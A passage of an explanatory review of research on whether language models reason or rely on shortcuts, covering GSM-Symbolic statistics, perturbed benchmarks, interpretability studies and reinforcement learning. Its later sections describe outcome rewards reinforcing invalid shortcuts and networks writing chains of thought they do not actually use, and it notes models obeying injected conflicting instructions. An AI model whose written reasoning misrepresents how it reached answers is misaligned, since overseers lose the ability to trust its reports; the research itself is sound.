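$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or 3 points. So a model that scores 90% could easily have a true accuracy of 85% or 95%.

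Fifty new sets give a precise average for the new questions but don't make the original score more precise. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the original questions and averaged 80.7% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points across sets. The standard error of that average is $2.94/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.42 points, so the 4.3-point difference looks very large, at about ten standard errors.

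But the original questions are one more version of each template. A set whose score is 4.3 points from the average is only 1.5 standard deviations away, which isn't unusual. For Phi-2, the difference is 3.3 standard deviations, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it would be if their results were independent. In the paper's results, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, but all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be slightly easier than most versions of their templates, nearly every model will do worse on the new ones.

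The paper also treats the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If each answer had independently had a 79.1% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would have been 4.1 points. The model's scores varied less than that, and a 12-point spread over 50 sets is unsurprising.

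In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues argued that the analysis needed a two-sample test, which allows for uncertainty in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix. They conceded that their results were not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions because they think a model that understands a question should solve it whatever the names are, so its results shouldn't vary like coin tosses. They compared a model to a pupil who can do all ten primary-school questions on a test and none of the ten secondary-school ones, and so scores 10 out of 20 every time. They also showed that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to solve the renamed version of a question it had originally got right.

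This is a fair standard for a perfect reasoner, and checking the same question in several versions is a good test of consistency. But a model that fails it may know the method and make occasional slips. The reply claims, without measuring it, that people's results would vary very little on such simple questions. The reply also doesn't support the claim about the average drop, since a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on the new versions overall.

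### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the basic comparison on 20 of the open-weight models. Nineteen scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

To test whether each drop was more than chance, they used a *mixed model*, which allows some templates to be harder than others:

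$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_t.$$

Here $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and $u_t$ is the easiness of template $t$. The quantity $e^{\beta_1}$ is an *odds ratio*. For Phi-2 it was 0.23, so on a template where Phi-2 had a 60% chance of solving the original question (odds of 1.5), its chance on a new version would be about 26% (odds of 0.345). The researchers refitted the statistical model up to 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates to see how much the estimate varied.

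Eight of the 20 language models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy when tested individually. Chance alone would produce about one at the 5% threshold. After correction for the 20 comparisons, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This doesn't show that the other 19 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a drop of 5 points is hard to detect. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.18 to 1.31, which is compatible with anything from a severe loss to a small gain. GSM1k, with 1,205 newly written problems, is better evidence that the drop is real for some model families, such as Phi and Mistral.

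The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. In *GSM-Symbolic*, five base models have exactly the same score on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts. For example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct both have 74.6%, but Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4% and 69.9% respectively. Most likely, someone copied the figures from one row to the other by mistake. Długosz and colleagues also found a drop of 7.1 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose score had barely changed in the original study, though the drop wasn't significant.

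### Larger numbers and other causes

The new questions also contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly. But when Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the original and new questions, they found that the share below a certain size differed by 12 percentage points, far more than chance would produce.

To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

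$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

A question containing 12 and 300 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.6. With $\gamma$ included in the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions, so they thought arithmetic unlikely to explain the large drops on the harder versions. But with four equations per question, these rates would give 95.7% and 93.4% of solutions without an arithmetic mistake. That difference of more than 2 points could explain part of the model's 7.9-point drop, but not all of it.

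Długosz and colleagues then removed the need for arithmetic by having the eight models write a short Python program for each question and running the programs to get the answers. With this prompt, Phi-2, which had shown the clearest drop, scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new versions. It could therefore set up the new problems as well as the old ones when it didn't have to calculate the answers.

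They conclude that Phi-2's problem is mainly arithmetic with larger numbers. But its performance drop with the usual prompt remained significant after they allowed for the size of the numbers, so something else must have helped it with the original questions. It may have memorised some of the original calculations during training, which would help when it worked out the answer itself but much less when it had to write a general program.

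Other models failed in different ways. The scores of Gemma 2 9B's base version and Mathstral, a mathematics model, dropped significantly only when the solved examples used their usual wording, and larger numbers didn't explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues think these two models were probably repeating learned patterns. For Llama 3 8B, rewording the solved examples lowered its score on the original questions from 55% to 21%, and it often gave no answer. The researchers suggest that it couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

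Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions when it was given reworded examples, but not when the examples listed the known quantities and the goal first. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. That explanation is doubtful, because the gap closed mainly through a fall in the model's score on the original questions, from 21% to 12%. Its score on the new versions rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%. The paper describes its explanations as hypotheses that would need to be tested by looking inside the models.

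Długosz and colleagues didn't test irrelevant clauses or OpenAI's models. Their criticism is a strong objection to the claim that new names and numbers reveal a general lack of reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the much larger drops on questions like the kiwi problem.

### When the old method stops working

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method unchanged. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters competition problems and includes a harder set of changes that make the original method fail.

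Changing a condition in a problem can break a method that still works when only the numbers change. For positive $x$, the smallest value of $x + 9/x$ is 6, at $x = 3$, because the sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product. If the 9 becomes 16, the same inequality gives the new minimum, 8. But if the 9 stays and $x$ must be at least 4, the inequality still gives 6, even though $x = 3$ is no longer allowed. The smallest value is now $4 + 9/4 = 6.25$, at $x = 4$.

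A model's accuracy on such questions is hard to interpret because the new problem may be more difficult than the original, so its wrong answers are more useful. If a model answers 6, it has probably applied the familiar method without checking the new condition, whereas scattered wrong answers would suggest that the problem was too hard for it.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to olympiad problems. It describes a competition on distinguishing robust reasoning from shortcuts, using 180 problems, half of them unpublished. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer for any allowed numbers, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they like. The paper reports that such versions can systematically mislead frontier models, including Qwen, GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. If so, the weakness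 isn't limited to the small models that did worst on GSM-Symbolic.

But the programs have to be right, and this is harder for olympiad problems than for school arithmetic. The organisers' published example asks for the length of a segment in a triangle as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and the answer is $m + n$. The program finds the fraction by trying every denominator up to 999 and keeping the closest. If the triangle has $BC = 101$, $CA = 120$ and $AB = 40$, which satisfies the program's stated conditions, the length is exactly

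$$\frac{6{,}212{,}409}{448{,}709}.$$

No denominator below 1,000 can give this, so the program would return a wrong answer, and a model that solved the problem correctly would get no credit. The organisers may filter out such cases at another stage. If they don't, some apparent failures would come from mistakes in the test.

### Increasing the stress in steps

Most of these studies apply each change at a single strength. In August 2026, Golsefid altered the 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic is based on in seven ways, each at up to five levels. Six of the changes keep the answer the same: paraphrasing, spelling mistakes and other noise, different formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model should point this out. After automatic checks, 4,473 questions remained.

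Golsefid defines a model's *collapse point* for each kind of change as the lowest level of that change at which the model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered questions. For a model that starts at 95%, the threshold is 76%. Measuring each model against its own score allows strong and weak models to be compared.

The four models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. The stronger ones handled paraphrases, noise and new formatting well. GPT-4o-mini did very badly on changes to the surrounding context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. So not all language models are easily misled by irrelevant text, although Golsefid's added sentences may be easier to ignore than the clause about five small kiwis.

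All four models' performance collapsed when the problem included conflicting instructions, such as to ignore part of it or use a different operation. This is a risk for anyone who deploys them, but it is poor evidence about reasoning, because a model may understand the problem and still follow the added instruction.

The models also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. This is similar to the mistake in the kiwi problem, where models also turned the numbers into operations without checking whether they made sense. The models were much better at noticing when a question left out essential information.

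### Humanity's First Exam

A model can have a high average score and still fail close variants of questions it solves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in November, presents a benchmark to measure this. It has 544 simple prompts, with or without images, in 136 families of four related prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

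Of the 18 models tested, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. On a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated runs and across the prompts in a family, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

How bad this is depends on how many right answers a family requires. Suppose a model needed one right answer to each of the four prompts. If its errors were independent and it was right 97% of the time, it would pass

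$$0.97^4 = 0.885$$

of the families. The average of 85.8% would then be close to what random slips would produce.

But the stricter score can't work this way. A model that is right 96% of the time would pass at least 84% of families, because even if every wrong answer fell in a different family, only $4 \times 4\% = 16\%$ of families would contain one. One of the top five passed 80.5%, and rounding can't fully explain the difference. The score must require more than four right answers per family, most likely sixteen, from four runs of each of the four prompts.

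If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right in $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of families. The models did far better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. At an error rate of 3%, a family averages 0.48 wrong answers out of sixteen. If only 14% of families contain any, those families average between three and four each. The top models are therefore consistently right on most families and unreliable on a few. They can usually succeed on those too, since all five scored 100% on the matching measure that ignores failures if another attempt succeeds.

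Across the benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers were visual, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that can't make out which mugs are steaming will fail however well it counts, so these errors are weak evidence of whether it has learned a general rule for counting.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompt in each family partly for its difficulty. They ran each candidate prompt four times on each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. A prompt that every model gets wrong 3% of the time would have a 46% chance of at least one error in twenty answers ($1 - 0.97^{20}$), so some prompts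 may have qualified because of a single chance error.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the benchmark in the previous six months. Newer models may well be more reliable, but prompts chosen because a model got them wrong will tend to look easier when retested. Google has also invited people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, which would keep the benchmark difficult by selecting for failure again.

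## 2023 to 2026: looking inside networks for a rule or a collection of cues

Długosz and colleagues had offered several explanations for the failures on altered questions, and said that testing them would require looking inside the models. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right. A program that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up each answer in a table would score the same on numbers below 100. The lookup program would fail on larger numbers, but if a neural network failed on them, the failure wouldn't show how it had got the smaller sums right.

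Anyone with a network's weights can examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as a taxi's current position. As with the hospitals in the chest X-ray study, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the network's answer changes as their explanation implies. In *ablation* they remove some activations or replace them with an average, and in *patching* they replace them with activations from a different input.

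### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind could memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly become accurate on new ones. *Faith and Fate* looked for this effect, called grokking, in multiplication but did not find it.

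Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks gets its answers. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The procedure they found uses angles:

1. The network turns each number $n$ into an angle $w_k n$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
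2. It adds the angles of the two inputs $a$ and $b$ by multiplying and combining these values. With $\alpha$ for the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ for the angle of $b$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

3. It compares the result with the angle of every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when the angles match and smaller otherwise.
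4. It adds up these values over the five $k$ and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 on this clock. With $k=14$, the number 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 50 has an angle of 70.1°. They add up to 210.3°, which is the angle of 37. The wrong answer 45 has an angle of 207.1°, and the cosine of the difference is 0.998, so 45 is hard to distinguish from 37, which gets a cosine of 1. The other four values of $k$ separate them. If all five count equally, the cosines add up to 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

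The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

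They also tracked how the procedure developed during training. By about 1,400 passes over the data, the network had memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric procedure gradually formed, while the loss on new pairs stayed high. That loss dropped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network shed its memorised answers. An ordinary test would have shown no progress for most of the time the network was learning the rule.

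The researchers attribute the switch to *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights. The trigonometric procedure requires smaller weights than memorising about 3,800 separate answers. In the bird photographs, by contrast, using the background and memorising the exceptions probably required smaller weights. Weight decay can therefore favour either the rule or the shortcut, depending on which requires smaller weights.

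*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network learned the same procedure when it received the numbers as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve modular addition with an algorithm that doesn't use these identities.

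### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Language models don't seem to do ordinary arithmetic by any single procedure like this. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one part of a model's activations at a time with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this shifted the answer. In the later layers, about 200 *neurons* (single activations) per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

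Many of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Others respond to only one of the numbers in the problem, for instance when it is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a *bag of heuristics*.

The correct answer to 226 − 68 can come from several rules, none of which identifies it alone. Suppose each of these rules adds one point to the answers it favours (the first is the neuron just described, and the others are invented for illustration):

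- the result is between 150 and 180;
- the result ends in 8, because 6 − 8 does;
- the result is between 140 and 165.

The numbers 168 and 178 get two points each, and only 158 gets three.

To check that the neurons matter, the researchers switched off all those that followed a given pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. This is better evidence than the classification of the neurons, which depends on patterns the researchers chose and on a cut-off for how well a neuron must match them. The researchers acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model.

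They also checked saved versions of Pythia-6.9B for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, and found none. From the earliest version that was good at arithmetic onwards, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Unlike the modular addition network, the model did not change from one mechanism to another.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found the planned rhymes, describes a related arrangement for addition. One path through the network estimates the sum, while a parallel path works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, suppose the first path estimates 92. The second path finds that the sum ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

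This method can be exact, though it isn't how schools teach addition. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum and the last digit is always right, only one number fits both, so the answer is always correct. If the estimate is sometimes too far off, the method will produce some answers that are wrong by a multiple of 10. For sums in the thousands, the estimate would still have to be within 4, which is much harder.

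A large enough set of heuristics can amount to an algorithm. The modular addition network also adds up several partial scores, none of which is reliable alone. But each of its scores follows one formula that holds for every pair of numbers, whereas a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is useful only in that range, and a model needs many others to cover the rest. A gap in the coverage would cause mistakes even on ordinary problems. Llama 3 8B does get some ordinary problems wrong, but in those cases the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, rather than being too few.

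Neither experiment tested whether the method extends to larger numbers. The modular addition network cannot represent a number above 112. Llama 3 8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues used only problems whose numbers and answers fit in one token. They note that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently.

### A map of Manhattan

Some researchers ask whether a network that predicts sequences has learned a *world model*, meaning the structure of whatever produced those sequences. A street map is a convenient test case because the true structure is known. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast", and the networks learned to predict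 the next direction. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after slightly altering the map's distances, and one on random walks.

All three almost always predicted a turn that was possible at the current intersection. To test them more strictly, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. A network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after either route. They also forced random detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. The last column, from later work by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026), gives the share of intersections that they could identify from the activations with at least 90% accuracy.

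| Training routes | Score for accepting the same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | Intersections identified from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99.6% |

The network trained on shortest routes seems to have failed on most routes that contained even one detour, although its score fell only from 99% to 69%. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of such routes have no detour at all, which would account for nearly all of the routes it completed.

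Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. The map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. Routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better reconstruction, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the impossible streets. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

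For the random-walk network, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann and colleagues examined its activations and found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection, along with information about which streets connect them. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another. In each test, both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. In 93% of 200 cases, the network produced the turn that was right for the new intersection. It never did so without the replacement, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

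So the network had a good map and used it, but it sometimes misidentified the taxi's current intersection. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because the network has only 1,600 numbers at each layer to represent them. When the taxi had made many turns and was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the correct intersection grew weak and another intersection's pattern could become stronger. Unlike the random errors in the earlier comparison, these errors weren't spread evenly, which may be why the reconstructed map looked so incoherent.

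Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. When detours were frequent, the same change raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network therefore struggles with detours partly because it loses track of its position, but there may be other causes.

The result doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify few intersections. A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so predicting such routes requires little knowledge of the streets on either side. Random walks cover many more situations. The random-walk training set also had about three times as many routes as the next largest set, so the kind of route may not be the only reason for the difference. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in the board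 game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games handled moves forced on it almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could go from predicting orbits to finding the law behind them, as astronomy did between Kepler and Newton. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

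They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers gave its predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned a different formula for each sample, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and never returned Newton's. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave the correct law for every sample.

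Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. But formulas that change from sample to sample may only mean that no simple law fits the predictions, since a formula-fitting program always returns something. The comparison also gave the other model an advantage. When the sun is much heavier than a planet, the planet's mass barely affects its path, so the coordinates contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the law.

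The network didn't need Newton's law for its original task either. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each orbit was an ellipse, and a network could continue it from its shape. This is a shortcut only if the aim goes beyond predicting positions to a model that scientists can use for other questions about the same planets, as the researchers intended. For that purpose, the experiment is a fair warning that accurate predictions don't guarantee knowledge that carries over to a related task.

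One hypothesis is that networks learn only as much about a situation as they need to predict what can come next. After further training to reconstruct Othello boards, one network often put pieces in the wrong places but produced a board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The random-walk taxi network shows that a network can have this tendency and still represent its situation in detail. Its internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns are similar, but distinct enough to identify almost every intersection. The similarity helps, because confusing two such intersections doesn't lead to an illegal turn.

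### Questions that need two facts

To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a person needs to know that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in the United States. A language model could answer without knowing the year, because her name and "United States" often appear together in its training text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without such direct associations, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory.

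The figure matches a result from Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer without the name, for instance when the Olympics question said only "the person" instead of "Scarlett Johansson". The models had to answer without writing intermediate steps, and a question counted only if the model knew both facts separately.

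For comparison, the researchers built a set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. Averaged over the models they compared, success on the strict set was about a third as high. The strict test had different questions and stricter scoring, and the gap reflects both. It is good evidence that careless tests exaggerate this ability, but it doesn't measure how much any one association contributes.

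Success also varied widely by type of question. GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time when the missing link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's birthplace, but only 5.7% of the time when the missing link was a year. About 96% of the questions in the strict set involve a year, so the model's overall success rate was only 7.6%. The same model would have scored far higher on a set with more questions about countries. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it succeeded 92.8% of the time.

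Other evidence shows that models can combine facts that never appeared together in their training data. Because the training data for OLMo 7B, a small model, is public, Yang and colleagues could confirm that the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in training, the model could recall both facts needed for 110 of the questions they examined. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned the separate facts. The success rate is low, but the correct answers are hard to explain by direct association between subject and answer.

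The activations of Mistral 7B show a similar pattern. The researchers could recover the missing link from them more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Pan and colleagues go further and say that models skip the link entirely on questions that allow shortcuts. The comparison between countries and years doesn't establish that, because both kinds of question came from the set without shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found substantial evidence that models identify the link but only moderate evidence that they then use it. Larger models were better at identifying the link but not at using it.

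### From small networks to frontier models

The most capable models whose internals these studies examined, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024. Yang and colleagues could test only the answers of GPT-4o and other commercial models, because outsiders don't have the weights. An AI company can examine its own models, but other researchers can't repeat the work.

Access to the weights isn't enough either. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network that did a single task, and they say larger models would require more automated methods. They also knew the correct rule in advance, and the researchers who studied the taxi networks had the true map to compare with the activations. Nobody has a comparable rule or map for most of what a frontier model does, so a researcher may not know what to look for.

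Results can depend on the method even when the truth is known. In the network trained on shortest routes, a probe by Vafa and colleagues identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but only 12.7% of intersections passed the later test by Beckmann and colleagues. Both figures can be correct, because the first is an average over positions, the second is the share of intersections above a threshold, and the teams read the activations in different ways. But the first figure alone would have made the network's map seem much better than it was.

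## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models on longer and unfamiliar problems

The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models should get rid of shortcuts that give wrong answers, since wrong answers receive no reward. But a shortcut that gives the right answers on the training problems receives as much reward as the intended solution.

### Wrong steps that end well

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can reinforce invalid reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, and cancelling the nines in 19/95 gives 1/5. Both answers are correct, but the method is invalid. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, although the true value is about 0.38. A program that checks only answers would reward the method on the first two problems, and training would then make every step in those chains of thought more likely, including the invalid cancellation.

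Suppose a model uses a shortcut with probability $p$ and the intended method otherwise. On the training problems, the shortcut gives the right answer in a fraction $r_s$ of cases and the intended method in a fraction $r_c$. The average reward is

$$J = p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_c.$$

If training adjusts a number $z$ that sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}J}{\mathrm{d}z} = p(1-p)(r_s - r_c).$$

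Training therefore favours whichever method is right more often on the training problems, whether or not it works elsewhere. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, and the model makes mistakes with the intended method that leave it right only 75% of the time, training favours the shortcut. Adding problems that defeat the shortcut lowers $r_s$, and more careful working raises $r_c$, so either change can make training favour the intended method instead. If both methods are always right, the gradient is zero and the model keeps using each method as often as it did at the start.

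The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model uses both methods equally often, but only about 0.001 when it uses one of them 99.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow to raise the probability of a method that the model rarely uses.

Developers can also reward each step if they have a way to check it. This is called *process supervision*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, compared the two kinds of reward on three small language models. They had another model rewrite 472 competition mathematics problems with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20.

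| Model | What earned the reward | Ordinary rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The models rewarded for final answers often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the usual order. The scores of the models rewarded for each step show that the changed problems weren't simply too hard. But the comparison doesn't include the models before this training, so it can't show whether rewarding answers created the habit or only failed to remove an existing one.

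Chen and colleagues also note that accuracy fell more for the 7B Qwen model than for the 3B one, and suggest that larger models may get better at memorising shortcuts. However, the 7B model was still more accurate under the changed rules, and both models kept about 55% of their ordinary accuracy.

The paper's main argument is theoretical. It gives a lower limit on a model's average loss on an out-of-distribution test:

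$$R_{\text{ood}} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of problems on which the shortcut still works, and $\delta$ is the minimum average loss on the rest. If the shortcut works on 70% of the problems and the average loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the overall loss is at least 0.15, no matter how many examples the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind can't fix such a model.

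But the proof assumes a model whose predictions already depend only on the shortcut, so the bound shows little more than that such a model fails where the shortcut does. A separate theorem is meant to explain why training would produce such a model. It assumes that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the intended reasoning, and that the intended reasoning doesn't help predict the reward once the model has the shortcut feature. A narrow dataset might satisfy both assumptions, but a few exceptions to the shortcut are enough to break the second. The two-weight model eventually learned the core feature from exceptions that made up 5% of its data.

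### Chains of thought in small networks

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The task was to apply two operations to a short string of letters and write down each result. One operation was the rot-13 cipher, which turns FACE into SNPR. The other moved the letters around in a cycle, so FACE became ACEF.

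The networks did almost perfectly on new strings with familiar combinations of operations, but failed almost completely on new combinations. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training, often adding or dropping letters so that the length matched the training strings. Changes to the prompt format did the most harm when they affected the letters or the names of the operations.

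One result shows how wrong steps can earn a reward when the final answer is right. The researchers trained networks to apply the two operations in one order and tested them on the reverse order. The networks wrote the steps in the order they had practised instead of the order requested, but their final answers were right because the order doesn't affect the result. For example, FACE becomes NPRS whether each letter is first moved 13 places along the alphabet (giving SNPR) or the first letter is first moved to the end (giving ACEF).

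Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning disappears outside the training distribution is too general. Their most extreme test used an operation that never appeared in training, so the networks could not have learned what it did. The new combinations are a fairer test, but training on only a few combinations does little to make a network learn each operation separately. And the small transformer that learned to follow chains of links from rewards for final answers did extend its method from four steps to eleven.

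A network may also write correct steps without using them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A typical example was 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. In some of the two million examples, they replaced the intermediate result (18 here) with a random number but kept the correct final answer. Training that rewards only final answers would also reward chains with this kind of error.

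The researchers tested whether a network used its middle step by changing that step and checking the answer. If the step was changed to 30 − 19, a network that works step by step should answer 11, while one that works directly from the question should still answer 96. The networks worked step by step when few of the training examples had corrupted steps, but skipped the middle step above a critical level of corruption.

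When the training data had no corruption, either method would have predicted it perfectly, and the networks learned to use the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because finishing 18 − 19 takes one operation and starting again from the question takes two. In this task, the bias favoured the intended procedure. A network that skips the step can still answer new questions correctly, so skipping isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, but the written steps no longer explain how the network got its answer.

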